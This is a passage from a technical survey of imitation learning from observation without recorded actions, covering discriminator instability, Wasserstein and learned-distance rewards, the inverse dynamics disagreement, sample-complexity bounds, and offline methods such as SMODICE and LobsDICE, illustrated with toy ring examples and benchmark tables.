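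The replay buffer alone does not explain this, because a version with the buffer but no planner or predictive model never succeeded on any of the real tasks. In simulation, a version that kept the planner and model but trained on-policy learned less efficiently and less stably than the full system.

### When the discriminator learns too fast

GAIfO's reward comes from a discriminator network trained against the policy network, and it can stop guiding the policy if the discriminator becomes too accurate. A learner that always goes counterclockwise on the ring produces only pairs with D* = 0. All of its steps earn 0, so the reward doesn't favor turning around unless the learner happens to try a clockwise step. The problem is worse with continuous states, because the learner's early movements may not overlap with the demonstrator's at all. A strong discriminator can then separate the two sets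 perfectly, and small improvements in the policy don't change its output.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that the reward −log(1 − D) grows sharply as the discriminator's output D approaches 1, from 2.3 at D = 0.9 to 6.9 at D = 0.999. If an overconfident discriminator gives a poor transition a score near 1 early in training, the reward can spike and destabilize the policy. The survey describes a simple fix called CREDO, which clips such outliers.

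In the 2019 robot arm experiment, performance declined after iteration 60, even with two common stabilizers, a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the linear controller had reached the limit of what it could represent while the discriminator kept improving.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means the amount moved times the distance moved. Imagine that the demonstrator is always at position 0 on a line and the learner is always at 10. If the learner moves to 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIfO's reward stays at log 2, its maximum, because the two still do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 1, so it registers the progress. To estimate this distance on state pairs, one trains a function h to maximize

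E_E[h(s,s')] − E_π[h(s,s')],

subject to the condition that h cannot differ between two inputs by more than the distance between them. A gradient penalty enforces this approximately by penalizing slopes that depart from 1. The function h replaces the discriminator, and its output can serve as the reward.

Another approach is to build a better discriminator. Burnwal and colleagues report that ordinary discriminator networks need careful tuning, and that a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, gave a more stable and informative reward.

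Slowing the discriminator down does not always help. On the real car's demonstration, MPAIL's discriminator could barely distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. Its costs ranged only from −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 on simulated demonstrations, and it needed more frequent updates. The policy can also get stuck imitating only part of the demonstration. In the simulated driving task, the demonstrator drove to a goal and sometimes circled near it. A learner could pick up the circling first and circle its starting point indefinitely, without exploring far enough to reach the goal.

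None of these remedies has made training fully stable. MPAIL2 used a Wasserstein-style reward, a gradient penalty and a planner, yet its success rate on a block-pushing task fell from 100% at the best saved checkpoint to 62% at the last one. On a pick-and-place task, it fell from 82% to 68%. Without the planner, success at block pushing fell from 64% to 34%. Finding the best checkpoint required human labels of success, which a system that learns only from observation would not have.

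### Differences that do not matter for the task

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sets of data, relevant or not. Suppose each state on the ring also records the color of the floor, which is white in the demonstrations and gray where the learner practices. The ideal discriminator returns 0 for all of the learner's pairs, clockwise or not, so the reward carries no information about direction. More training does not help, because the learner's actions cannot change the floor's color.

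The Wasserstein distance has a related weakness because it depends on how we choose to measure the distance between two states. This is usually the straight-line distance between their coordinates. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall are close by this measure, although the path between them may be long. Changing the units of one coordinate also changes how much that coordinate contributes to the distance.

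Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, presented at ICLR 2026, address this by learning the distance first. Their method, LWAIL, works in two stages:

1. The learner moves at random and records 10,000 state pairs. From these, a network learns to predict how often an agent that starts in state s and heads for a goal z will visit some other state. Part of the network turns s into a list of numbers φ(s), arranged so that distances between these lists reflect how the environment lets an agent move.
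2. With φ fixed, the program trains h on the pairs (φ(s), φ(s')) and squashes its output to between 0 and 1 to get a reward. The policy then trains off-policy on this reward.

In the main experiment, each method learned from one demonstration without actions and a million steps of practice. The scores below are averages over five training runs. On the same scale, the demonstrator scores between 88 and 117, depending on the task. HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot, and Ant is a four-legged one. DIFO uses a diffusion discriminator, and OPOLO is an earlier off-policy method.

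| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | 58.7 | 29.8 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| OPOLO | 99.2 | 59.0 | 37.1 | 129.5 | 81.2 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| LWAIL without φ | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |

LWAIL has the best average, but several methods beat it on Ant. The learned distance made little difference on Hopper and HalfCheetah but a large difference on Walker2D and Ant. It mattered even more in a medium-sized maze when the learner started from slightly unfamiliar positions. The score there stayed at about 143 with the learned distance but fell from 118 to −17 without it.

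The baselines' scores require some caution. GAIL averaged only 1.9 in this comparison, even with the demonstrator's actions, although Ho and Ermon had found it effective with very few demonstrations. A million steps may be too few for an on-policy method, or the settings may not have suited it. The learned distance does not improve every method. When Yang and colleagues added it to WDAIL, an older Wasserstein method that uses actions, the average fell from 90 to 53. Their theoretical argument for φ also assumes nearly deterministic dynamics. LWAIL tolerated small random disturbances to its actions, but its average fell from 96 to 46 under the largest ones tested.

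Results also depend on how such a representation is trained. MPAIL2's encoder learns only to predict the robot's own observations. When Han and colleagues also trained it on the reward and value losses, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs. During a collapse, the reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behavior, and total successes fell by more than half.

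Some irrelevant differences come from the demonstrator's body or habits. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) criticizes adversarial methods for relying heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations. These methods can push the learner to follow the demonstrator's path even when the current situation calls for a different one. If the demonstrator is faster or more flexible than the learner, the learner cannot produce some of its state pairs, and the discriminator can easily use these to distinguish the two. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's own experience to estimate how feasible each demonstrated transition is, and weights the transitions accordingly when training GAIfO's discriminator.

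## How matching state pairs differs from matching actions

GAIL's discriminator classifies state-action pairs, while GAIfO's classifies state pairs. A learner can match the demonstrator's state pairs without matching its state-action pairs, as the forceful walker on the ring does. Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that the two objectives differ by exactly one quantity when the learner and demonstrator have the same dynamics.

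They call this quantity the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. Write ρ_π(s,a,s') for how often the learner is in state s, takes action a and arrives in s'. Write ρ_π(a|s,s') for the probability that the learner used action a, given that it went from s to s', and ρ_E(a|s,s') for the same probability for the demonstrator. Then

disagreement = Σ ρ_π(s,a,s') log (ρ_π(a|s,s') / ρ_E(a|s,s')).

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the learner's steps, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the demonstrator and the learner use the same mix of actions for every state pair the learner produces.

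### Splitting the divergence in two

With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the theorem is

D(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)) = D(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) + disagreement.

The proof calculates the divergence between the two sets of triples (s,a,s') in two ways:

1. A triple's frequency is ρ(s,a) T(s'|s,a). In the ratio ρ_π(s,a,s') / ρ_E(s,a,s'), the dynamics T appear above and below the line and cancel. The divergence between triples therefore equals the divergence between state-action pairs, the left-hand side of the theorem.
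2. The same frequency is also ρ(s,s') ρ(a|s,s'). The logarithm of the ratio is now a sum of two logarithms. Averaging them over the learner's triples gives the two terms on the right-hand side.

Since the disagreement cannot be negative, matching state-action pairs always matches state pairs too, but the reverse need not hold.

For an example, take a learner on the ring that uses gentle and forceful clockwise steps equally often. Its state pairs match the demonstrator's exactly, so the state-pair divergence is 0. The demonstrator steps gently 90% of the time, so the state-action divergence is

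0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). All of it is disagreement.

On the slippery ring, where a gentle step fails one time in five, state pairs reveal a little of the difference between the learner and the demonstrator. This learner stays put in 10% of its steps and the demonstrator in 18%. The total divergence is still 0.511, but 0.025 now comes from the state pairs and 0.486 from the disagreement. The state-pair divergence reaches zero only if the learner steps gently 90% of the time, so GAIfO could in principle recover the demonstrator's mix, although the signal is weak. A large disagreement early in training is therefore not necessarily permanent, since only the part that can remain after the state pairs match is a permanent loss.

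The first step of the proof requires the learner and demonstrator to have the same dynamics. If they don't, T does not cancel and a third term remains. Dynamics can differ even between two robots of the same make. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a draining battery, a different floor surface and a heavier load as causes.

GAIL and GAIfO use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the ring, both Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite if the learner ever steps counterclockwise, because the demonstrator never does, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite. Yang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with an error term that goes to zero as the learner's distribution of state pairs approaches the demonstrator's.

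The theorem concerns matching behavior and is only loosely linked to reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in average reward per step to √(D/2), where D is the state-action divergence. For the half-gentle learner, this limit is 0.51, while the actual shortfall is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. An always-gentle learner has a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.105, yet it earns 0.05 more per step than the demonstrator. If the true reward depends only on state pairs, a disagreement of any size does not lower the reward.

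### Lowering an upper bound on the disagreement

Demonstrations without actions do not give ρ_E(a|s,s'), so one cannot calculate the disagreement from them. Yang and colleagues' method, inverse-dynamics-disagreement minimization (IDDM), lowers an upper bound on it instead. Suppose that training has already brought the state-pair divergence to zero. The disagreement is then the whole state-action divergence, which one can write as

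disagreement = −H_π(s,a) − Σ ρ_π(s,a) log ρ_E(s,a).

H_π(s,a) is the *entropy* of the learner's state-action measure, which is higher the more evenly the learner spreads itself over states and actions. The second term still involves the demonstrator's actions. Replacing it with the largest value that any policy could give it turns it into a constant:

disagreement ≤ −H_π(s,a) + constant.

A learner can raise its own entropy without knowing anything about the demonstrator. But a lower bound does not guarantee a lower disagreement, as the ring shows. A forceful step from a given position has a share of 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.025 in the demonstrator's measure, so the constant is −log 0.025 = 3.69 if one considers only policies that always go clockwise. (Over all policies it would be infinite, because the demonstrator never steps counterclockwise.)

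| Share of gentle steps | Entropy of the action choice | Upper bound | Disagreement | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 90% (demonstrator) | 0.33 | 1.98 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.511 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.5 |

If a learner that always chooses the gentle action switches to choosing the two clockwise actions with equal probability, which maximizes its entropy over them, the bound falls from 2.30 to 1.61. But the disagreement rises from 0.105 to 0.511, and the learner loses a quarter of its reward.

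The entropy term should help when the demonstrator uses equivalent actions about equally often, because the second term is then nearly the same for every learner that matches the state pairs. It also helps a learner that has settled on an action the demonstrator rarely takes. For example, an always-forceful learner reduces its disagreement from 2.30 to 0.511 by moving to an even mix. An even mix also limits the harm from guessing wrong. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator uses one of the two actions 90% of the time, but not which one. Its disagreement is 0.105 if it commits to the right action, 2.30 if it commits to the wrong one, and 0.511 if it mixes them evenly.

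To calculate the entropy, Yang and colleagues split it into H_π(a|s) + H_π(s). The first part, the policy entropy, is the average of −log π(a|s) over the learner's practice. The entropy of the states is harder, since there is no formula for how often a policy visits each state. They use the identity

H_π(s) = I_π(s; (s',a)) + H_π(s|s',a).

The *mutual information* I measures how much s' and a reveal about the previous state s. The last term is the uncertainty about s that remains. If that term is zero, the state entropy equals the mutual information. A neural network can estimate the mutual information by learning to tell real triples from triples in which s comes from another step.

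The paper justifies dropping the last term by assuming deterministic dynamics. This works on the ring, where an agent that reaches position 2 by moving clockwise must have come from position 1. But dropping the term requires that s' and a determine s, and determinism guarantees only that s and a determine s'. In a maze, an agent can reach a cell beside a wall by stepping toward the wall from the cell before, or it can already be in that cell, take the same action and stay where it is. The mutual information then underestimates the state entropy.

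The full loss that IDDM minimizes is

L = D(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) − λ_p H_π(a|s) − λ_s I_π(s; (s',a)).

A discriminator on state pairs handles the first term, as in GAIfO. The weights on the other two terms, λ_p and λ_s, were 0.01 and 0.1 in the main comparison. PPO updates the policy.

The mutual-information term fits poorly with the theory because the bound assumes that the state pairs already match. In that case, the learner also visits each state as often as the demonstrator, so its state entropy is fixed and the term cannot change it. The term can only make a difference earlier in training, when it rewards the learner for visiting a wider range of states.

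### A maze with interchangeable actions

Yang and colleagues first tested the theory in a small maze, where they could control how many actions lead to the same result. Reaching the target adds 100 to the score, and each ordinary move subtracts 1. They then added substitutes for each move, such as jumping instead of walking, which lead to the same cell but subtract 5. None of the imitation methods had access to these rewards. The table shows the average score for each number of interchangeable actions per direction.

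| Actions per direction | GAIL (with actions) | IDDM | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| 11 | 69 | 49.0 | 28.3 |

With one action per direction, the dynamics are injective and the three methods do equally well, as the theorem predicts. As more actions are added per direction, GAIfO falls further behind GAIL. GAIL also does worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the imitation problem getting harder.

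GAIfO was probably choosing at random among the interchangeable actions. A score of about 87 with one action per direction implies a path of about 13 steps. By a rough calculation, a learner that took the same path but chose its actions this way would score about 61, 48 and 40 in the other three rows. GAIfO's scores are close to the first two figures and lower than the third, as expected from a method with no information about which action has the smaller penalty.

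IDDM has no such information either, and its entropy term pushes it toward using the interchangeable actions equally. Yet it scored 4 to 9 points more than random choice would. These margins are only a little larger than the spread the paper reports for IDDM's scores, so they may be partly luck. If they are real, the entropy bound does not explain them.

### Six control tasks

The main comparison covered six simulated control tasks, with five training runs per method on each task. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward. Each task had 50,000 demonstrated state pairs, except CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), which had 5,000. The scores are average returns under each task's true reward.

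| Task | GAIfO on single states | GAIfO on state pairs | IDDM | GAIL (with actions) | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 198 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pendulum | 952 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 1,089 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,023 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,897 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −5,062 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

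IDDM did about as well as GAIL on the first four tasks. It closed three quarters of the gap between GAIfO and GAIL on HalfCheetah and about three fifths of it on Ant. Behavioral cloning from observation beat GAIfO on the last three tasks but reached only 562 on Ant. A hand-designed reward for matching the demonstrator's joint angles and speeds did fairly well on Hopper, with 2,293, and badly on Ant, with −985.

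Yang and colleagues conclude that the disagreement accounts for much of GAIfO's performance loss. IDDM clearly improved returns, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation, because returns do not measure the disagreement itself. Cheng and colleagues tested the same two methods, as did Torabi and colleagues, and both studies found that adversarial imitation did about equally well on Hopper with and without actions. Cheng and colleagues also argue that the disagreement should be close to zero for many robots. Yang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Torabi and colleagues' because the two studies used different physics simulators and demonstrations. But if such details can create or remove the performance gap on Hopper, missing actions are not its whole cause.

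GAIL and IDDM also had a policy-entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, while GAIfO had none. This bonus keeps a policy from settling on one behavior too early, whether or not any actions are interchangeable. Tests on HalfCheetah suggest that this general benefit matters. With λ_p at 0.001 and no mutual-information term, the average score was 4,658, compared with 3,955 for GAIfO. Adding the mutual-information term with a weight of 0.1 raised it to 5,541. By the argument above, this second improvement must come from an earlier stage of training than the one the bound describes, so better exploration is the more likely explanation.

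The difference between matching state pairs and matching actions is most likely to matter in the Ant task. The robot's four legs can push against one another, so different torques may produce the same movement. Ant's standard reward also penalizes large motor commands, while an objective that matches only state pairs does not.

### What missing actions cost in practice and exploration

Even when every state pair determines the action, so that the two objectives are equal, a learner without recorded actions must also find out which of its own actions leads from s to s'. Researchers have studied theoretically how much practice the learner needs to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. Their results concern return under an unknown cost function that depends on states, and the learner may achieve that return by behaving differently from the demonstrator. Sun and colleagues point out that two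 policies can have almost the same expected cost without visiting similar states.

Their algorithm, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), learns a separate policy for each of the H time steps of an episode, in order:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, then take one action at random and record the observation that follows. Repeat this many times.
2. Choose the policy for the current step so that the observations that follow it resemble the demonstrator's at the same time, as judged by a limited class of discriminators.
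3. Fix this policy and move on to the next step.

With K available actions, the number of practice episodes that FAIL needs grows in proportion to

H K log(|Π||F|) / ε²,

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and discriminators. The learner's expected cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about H²ε, plus an error that depends on how well the class of discriminators suits the task. The number of possible observations does not appear in the formula, which matters for images, since a robot may never see the same image twice.

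The discriminators must be limited. If there are so many possible observations that no two recordings share one, an unrestricted discriminator can perfectly separate the demonstrator's recordings from anyone else's, even those of a learner that follows exactly the same policy. Sun and colleagues prove that, in this case, the right policy and a wrong one look equally different from the demonstrator unless the sample is very large.

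Demonstrations without actions can still greatly reduce the number of episodes a learner needs. Sun and colleagues construct a family of tasks with two actions, H steps and 2^H − 1 states. Without demonstrations, any reinforcement learning algorithm needs on the order of 2^H/ε² episodes to reliably find a nearly optimal policy. With a single state-only demonstration from an optimal demonstrator, a number proportional to H is enough, because the learner can try both actions at each step and keep the one that leads to the demonstrator's next state. For H = 20, this reduces the requirement from over a million episodes to a few dozen. Sun and colleagues designed these tasks to show the contrast, so the reduction on an ordinary task could be much smaller.

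Kidambi and colleagues compared learning from states alone with learning from recorded actions. Their algorithm, MobILE, learns a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Unlike an inverse dynamics model, a forward model does not depend on anyone's policy. MobILE then looks for the policy that solves

min_π max_f { E_π[f(s) − b(s,a)] − E_E[f(s)] },

where the model simulates the learner's states, f is a candidate cost and b is a bonus for actions whose results the model cannot yet predict well. In familiar territory the learner has to match the demonstrator's states. In unfamiliar territory the bonus offsets the penalty for not matching them, so the learner is free to explore.

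For a task with S states and A actions, the best policy that MobILE finds in T practice episodes has an expected cost that exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about

H³ S √(A/T) + H √(ln|F| / N),

where N is the number of demonstrated states. More demonstrations shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with practice, and Kidambi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid its dependence on A and T. Even with unlimited demonstrations, there are tasks where the total excess cost over T episodes is at least proportional to √(AT).

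The proof models the learner's problem as a multi-armed bandit. Suppose each of A levers opens a door with some probability, and the demonstrator always pulls the best one. Unlimited recordings of the door would show exactly how often the best lever works but not which lever it is, so the learner has to try them. A single recorded action would identify the best lever. If the learner explores by trying levers at random, as simple methods do, its total regret (how far it falls short of always pulling the best lever) grows like T^(2/3) over T episodes instead of √T. Over a million episodes, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

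For behavioral cloning with recorded actions, Kidambi and colleagues cite a bound of H²√(S ln A / N), which depends on the number of actions, A, only through its logarithm. If A rises from 10 to 1,000, cloning needs three times as many demonstrations to keep the same guarantee, while MobILE needs a hundred times as much interaction with the environment.

The learner can find the best lever through practice because the states show whether the door opened, but no amount of practice on the ring can reveal whether the demonstrator minded using force.

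On five simulated tasks, MobILE matched or exceeded behavioral cloning and GAIL, although both used the demonstrator's actions. With ten demonstrations, it reached 1.11 times the demonstrator's score on Hopper and 0.98 times on Walker2D. Without the exploration bonus, it learned more slowly or failed to match the demonstrator.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the demonstrator reveals its actions on request. Its algorithm, OVI, runs the learner and asks which action the demonstrator would take in the states the learner reaches. OVI also aims to match the demonstrator's return rather than the states it visits. The number of questions it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. Sun and colleagues had analyzed a similar setting with hidden actions, in which the demonstrator takes over for one step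 and the learner sees only the next observation. Their bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of actions. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that hidden actions cause the difference when the learner can question the demonstrator. When it cannot, Kidambi and colleagues' lower bound shows that hidden actions do make learning harder.

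## Rewards on single states and rewards on state pairs

Without recorded actions, a discriminator can classify single states or pairs of successive states. A pair contains everything a single state does and more, and a formula much like the one in the last section gives the difference:

D(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) = D(ρ_π(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)) + Σ ρ_π(s) D(P_π(s'|s) ‖ P_E(s'|s)).

P_π(s'|s) is the probability that the learner moves from s to s', whichever action it takes, and P_E(s'|s) is the same probability for the demonstrator. The first term on the right compares how often the two visit each state, and the second compares where they go next from each state. A reward on single states can reduce only the first term. The learner and demonstrator have the same dynamics throughout this section.

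If a demonstrator moves clockwise around a ring of states and a learner moves counterclockwise with the same state frequencies, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions is 0 on single states and ln 2, its maximum, on state pairs. *LobsDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a learner recovers a counterclockwise motion by matching state pairs but can miss it by matching single states.

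This happens because the ring is closed. Suppose a wall between positions 4 and 1 turns the ring into a corridor, and the agent still has to move at every step. Every visit to position 1 is followed by a step to 2, so the frequency of position 1 determines the frequency of the pair (1,2). Every arrival at 1 comes from 2, which determines the frequency of (2,1). The remaining visits to 2 must lead to 3, and so on down the corridor. If both agents start in the same way, equal state frequencies then imply equal pair frequencies, so using single states instead of pairs loses no information.

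Walking is more like the ring, since a stride ends in roughly the pose it began with. A recording of the joint angles contains the same poses equally often when played backward, so any reward on single poses has the same average in both directions.

### Adding velocity to the state

Now suppose the recording of the ring also gives the direction of the step that led to each position. The demonstrator is always in a state such as "position 2, moving clockwise", and the learner in one such as "position 2, moving counterclockwise". Each of the demonstrator's four states has a share of 1/4 in its own data and 0 in the learner's, so its share in the average of the two, m, is 1/8. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

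½ Σ ρ_E(s) log(ρ_E(s)/m(s)) + ½ Σ ρ_π(s) log(ρ_π(s)/m(s)) = ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = ln 2.

It was 0 without the velocities. (This assumes that both are already moving in the first frame. If they start from rest, they share their first state and the divergence is γ ln 2.)

The discriminator still takes one state, but a position and a velocity together contain the same information as two successive positions. Whether a reward counts as state-only therefore depends partly on what the state includes. For a simulated robot, a single state usually includes joint velocities as well as joint angles, so a method that scores single states can distinguish forward from backward motion. In the IDDM comparison in the last section, pairs nevertheless did much better than single states on the double pendulum and Ant. The standard versions of these tasks include velocities in the state, so direction is unlikely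 to be the reason. Two states with velocities also show the acceleration, which gives some information about the forces, and this may have helped.

Single states aren't always sufficient, even when they include velocity. The figure of eight in Motion #84 crosses itself. An idealized demonstrator leaves the crossing in direction A, walks the left loop and returns in direction B. It then continues straight into the right loop and returns in direction A. A learner could instead toss a coin at each arrival to choose its next loop, turning sharply if necessary. Over a long walk it would complete about as many left laps as right laps, so it would visit each combination of position and velocity about as often as the demonstrator does. Only a pair of states can show the learner's sharp turn from arriving in direction B to leaving in direction A, which the demonstrator never makes.

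### Longer windows and the time between frames

If the recording contains positions without velocities, even a reward on state pairs cannot detect the sharp turn. The learner steps from the end of the left loop to the crossing, then from the crossing to the start of the left loop. The demonstrator makes each of these steps as often as the learner does, but never one right after the other. Detecting the difference requires three successive positions, which is equivalent to two successive states with velocity.

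A window of two states is long enough if the state is complete and neither policy relies on memory. Dividing ρ(s,s') by ρ(s) gives P(s'|s), which, together with the starting distribution, determines the probability of every longer sequence. Longer windows then only spread the data over more possible sequences. For example, an agent that can step either way around the ring produces 8 different pairs, 16 triples and 2,048 windows of ten positions.

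Longer windows of states are useful when the state is incomplete, as in video, where a single frame doesn't show speed, so designers often stack several. They also help when the demonstrator acts from memory. For example, if it walks each loop twice before changing loops, state pairs show that it turns on half of its arrivals at the crossing, but not that it alternates between turning and going straight.

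The time between frames matters as well. Suppose a camera films the clockwise demonstrator but keeps only some of the frames:

| Frames kept | Demonstrator's pairs | Apparent motion |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | (1,2), (2,3), … | Clockwise |
| Every second | (1,3), (2,4), … | Same for both directions |
| Every third | (1,4), (2,1), … | Counterclockwise |
| Every fourth | (1,1), (2,2), … | Standing still |

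If the demonstrations keep only every second frame, the divergence between clockwise and counterclockwise pairs falls from ln 2 to 0. If they keep only every third frame and the learner's own pairs come from every step, GAIfO would train the learner to walk backward. Wagon wheels in films seem to turn backward for the same reason. Velocities calculated from the frames contain the same error, unlike velocities measured by a sensor.

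Frames can also be too close together to estimate speed accurately. Suppose a walker's hip moves at 1.2 m/s and each measured position is off by about 1 mm, independently of the others. At 100 frames a second, the hip moves 12 mm between frames, and the estimated speed is off by about 0.14 m/s, or 12%. With frames a tenth of a second apart, the error falls to about 1%, but the estimate averages out any change of speed within that interval.

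The learner's pairs must also have the same time spacing as the demonstrator's. If the learner records a state every 0.02 seconds and the demonstrator every 0.01, the learner covers twice the distance per pair at the same speed. A discriminator can then separate the two sets perfectly without learning anything about the gait. Single states that include measured speeds avoid this problem.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

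The methods so far let the learner practice. In *offline* imitation from observation it cannot, perhaps because practice would be expensive or dangerous. Instead, it has a small set of demonstrations without actions and a background dataset of many steps (s,a,s') that other policies of unknown quality took with the learner's body. The background data is the only source of information about the learner's dynamics, and the reward has to identify which of its steps are worth copying.

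SMODICE, which Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, does this with single states. Write ρ_O for the frequencies in the background data. The aim is to make D(ρ_π(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)) small, but that requires the learner's state frequencies, which one normally gets by running the learner. The derivation brings in the background data in two steps:

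1. Multiply and divide by ρ_O(s) inside the logarithm. The divergence becomes Σ ρ_π(s) log(ρ_O(s)/ρ_E(s)) + D(ρ_π(s) ‖ ρ_O(s)).
2. Replace the last term with D(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_O(s,a)). This is at least as large, because adding actions can only make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The result is the bound

D(ρ_π(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)) ≤ Σ ρ_π(s) log(ρ_O(s)/ρ_E(s)) + D(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_O(s,a)).

To minimize the right-hand side, the learner maximizes its average of the reward

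R(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_O(s))

while keeping its states and actions close to those in the background data. The derivation assumes that the background data includes every state the demonstrator visits.

Unlike GAIfO's reward, R compares the demonstrator with data that never changes, so training can have three separate stages:

1. A discriminator learns to separate the demonstrator's states from the background states, and R is calculated from its output.
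2. A value function V, which estimates the worth of being in a state, is fitted to the background data. In one version, it minimizes (1 − γ) times the average of V over starting states plus half the average of (R(s) + γV(s') − V(s) + 1)² over background steps.
3. Each background step gets the weight max(0, R(s) + γV(s') − V(s) + 1), and behavioral cloning copies the background actions with these weights.

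The expression R(s) + γV(s') − V(s) is high when a step turns out better than predicted by V. Although R ignores actions, two actions that lead from the same state to different next states can get different weights. A gentle and a forceful clockwise step on the ring lead to the same next state, so they get the same weight. The learner then uses them in the same proportion as the background policies did, even if the demonstrator preferred one of them.

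### The same bound on pairs

*Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) had introduced OPOLO, which applies the same kind of bound to pairs:

D(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) ≤ Σ ρ_π(s,s') log(ρ_O(s,s')/ρ_E(s,s')) + D(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_O(s,a)).

The two bounds differ in how loose they are. Kim and colleagues point out that the gap in the bound on pairs is the inverse dynamics disagreement between the learner and the background data, which is zero if each pair determines the action. The gap in SMODICE's bound is the average divergence between the learner's policy and the background policy, which is zero only if the learner acts as the background policy does. Minimizing SMODICE's bound therefore pulls the learner toward the background behavior, even with unlimited data and deterministic dynamics.

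LobsDICE avoids the bound. It minimizes

D(ρ_π(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')) + α D(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_O(s,a)),

where the designer chooses α. The difficulty is that the pair frequencies depend on the state-action frequencies through a sum over actions inside a logarithm. Kim and colleagues treat the two sets of frequencies as separate variables and add the constraint Σₐ ρ(s,a) T(s'|s,a) = ρ(s,s'). The whole problem then reduces to one convex minimization, with no contest between a policy and a discriminator. (The version for large problems uses a further approximation, which is exact when the dynamics are deterministic.) Kim and colleagues also derive a version for single states.

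A less consistent demonstrator on the ring lets us separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the penalty. This demonstrator steps clockwise 90% of the time and counterclockwise 10%, while the background policies choose each direction with equal probability. All steps are gentle and the walks are long. The table shows how often the best learner under each objective steps clockwise. All divergences are Kullback–Leibler.

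| Objective | Recorded state | Clockwise steps |
|---|---|---|
| SMODICE | Position | 50% |
| SMODICE | Position and velocity | 75% |
| LobsDICE for single states, α = 0.1 | Position and velocity | 86% |
| LobsDICE, α = 1 | Position | 75% |
| LobsDICE, α = 0.1 | Position | 88% |
| OPOLO's bound | Position | 90% |

In the first row, R is zero everywhere, so the learner copies the background data. With velocities, SMODICE's objective is the sum of the learner's divergence from a 90:10 mix and its divergence from a 50:50 mix. The sum is smallest at odds of 3:1, the geometric mean of 9:1 and 1:1.

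Adding velocity to the state accounts for the rise from 50% to 75%. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the penalty, since a single-state objective with a weaker penalty reaches 86%. Pairs with a strong penalty do no better than SMODICE with velocity. But pairs have an advantage in the bound, because on this ring a pair determines the action, so OPOLO's gap is zero. The gap could reappear if the background policies also took forceful steps.

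For continuous tasks the two algorithms are closer than their derivations suggest. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, SMODICE weights a background step in proportion to exp(R(s) + γV(s') − V(s)). LobsDICE weights it in proportion to

exp((r(s,s') + γV(s') − V(s)) / (1 + α)), where r(s,s') = log(ρ_E(s,s')/ρ_O(s,s')).

At α = 0, the only difference is the input to the reward. Changing only that input would be the cleanest test of the reward's form.

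### Scores with mixed-quality data

The main experiments are less controlled. Kim and colleagues first tested LobsDICE on small, randomly generated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting, and measured how far the learner's state-pair frequencies were from the demonstrator's. In nearly deterministic tasks, LobsDICE, OPOLO and two methods that infer the missing actions did equally well. In more random tasks, only LobsDICE kept getting closer to the demonstrator with more data, while the other methods stopped improving. OPOLO also scores state pairs, so its failure comes from the loose bound it optimizes, not the form of its reward.

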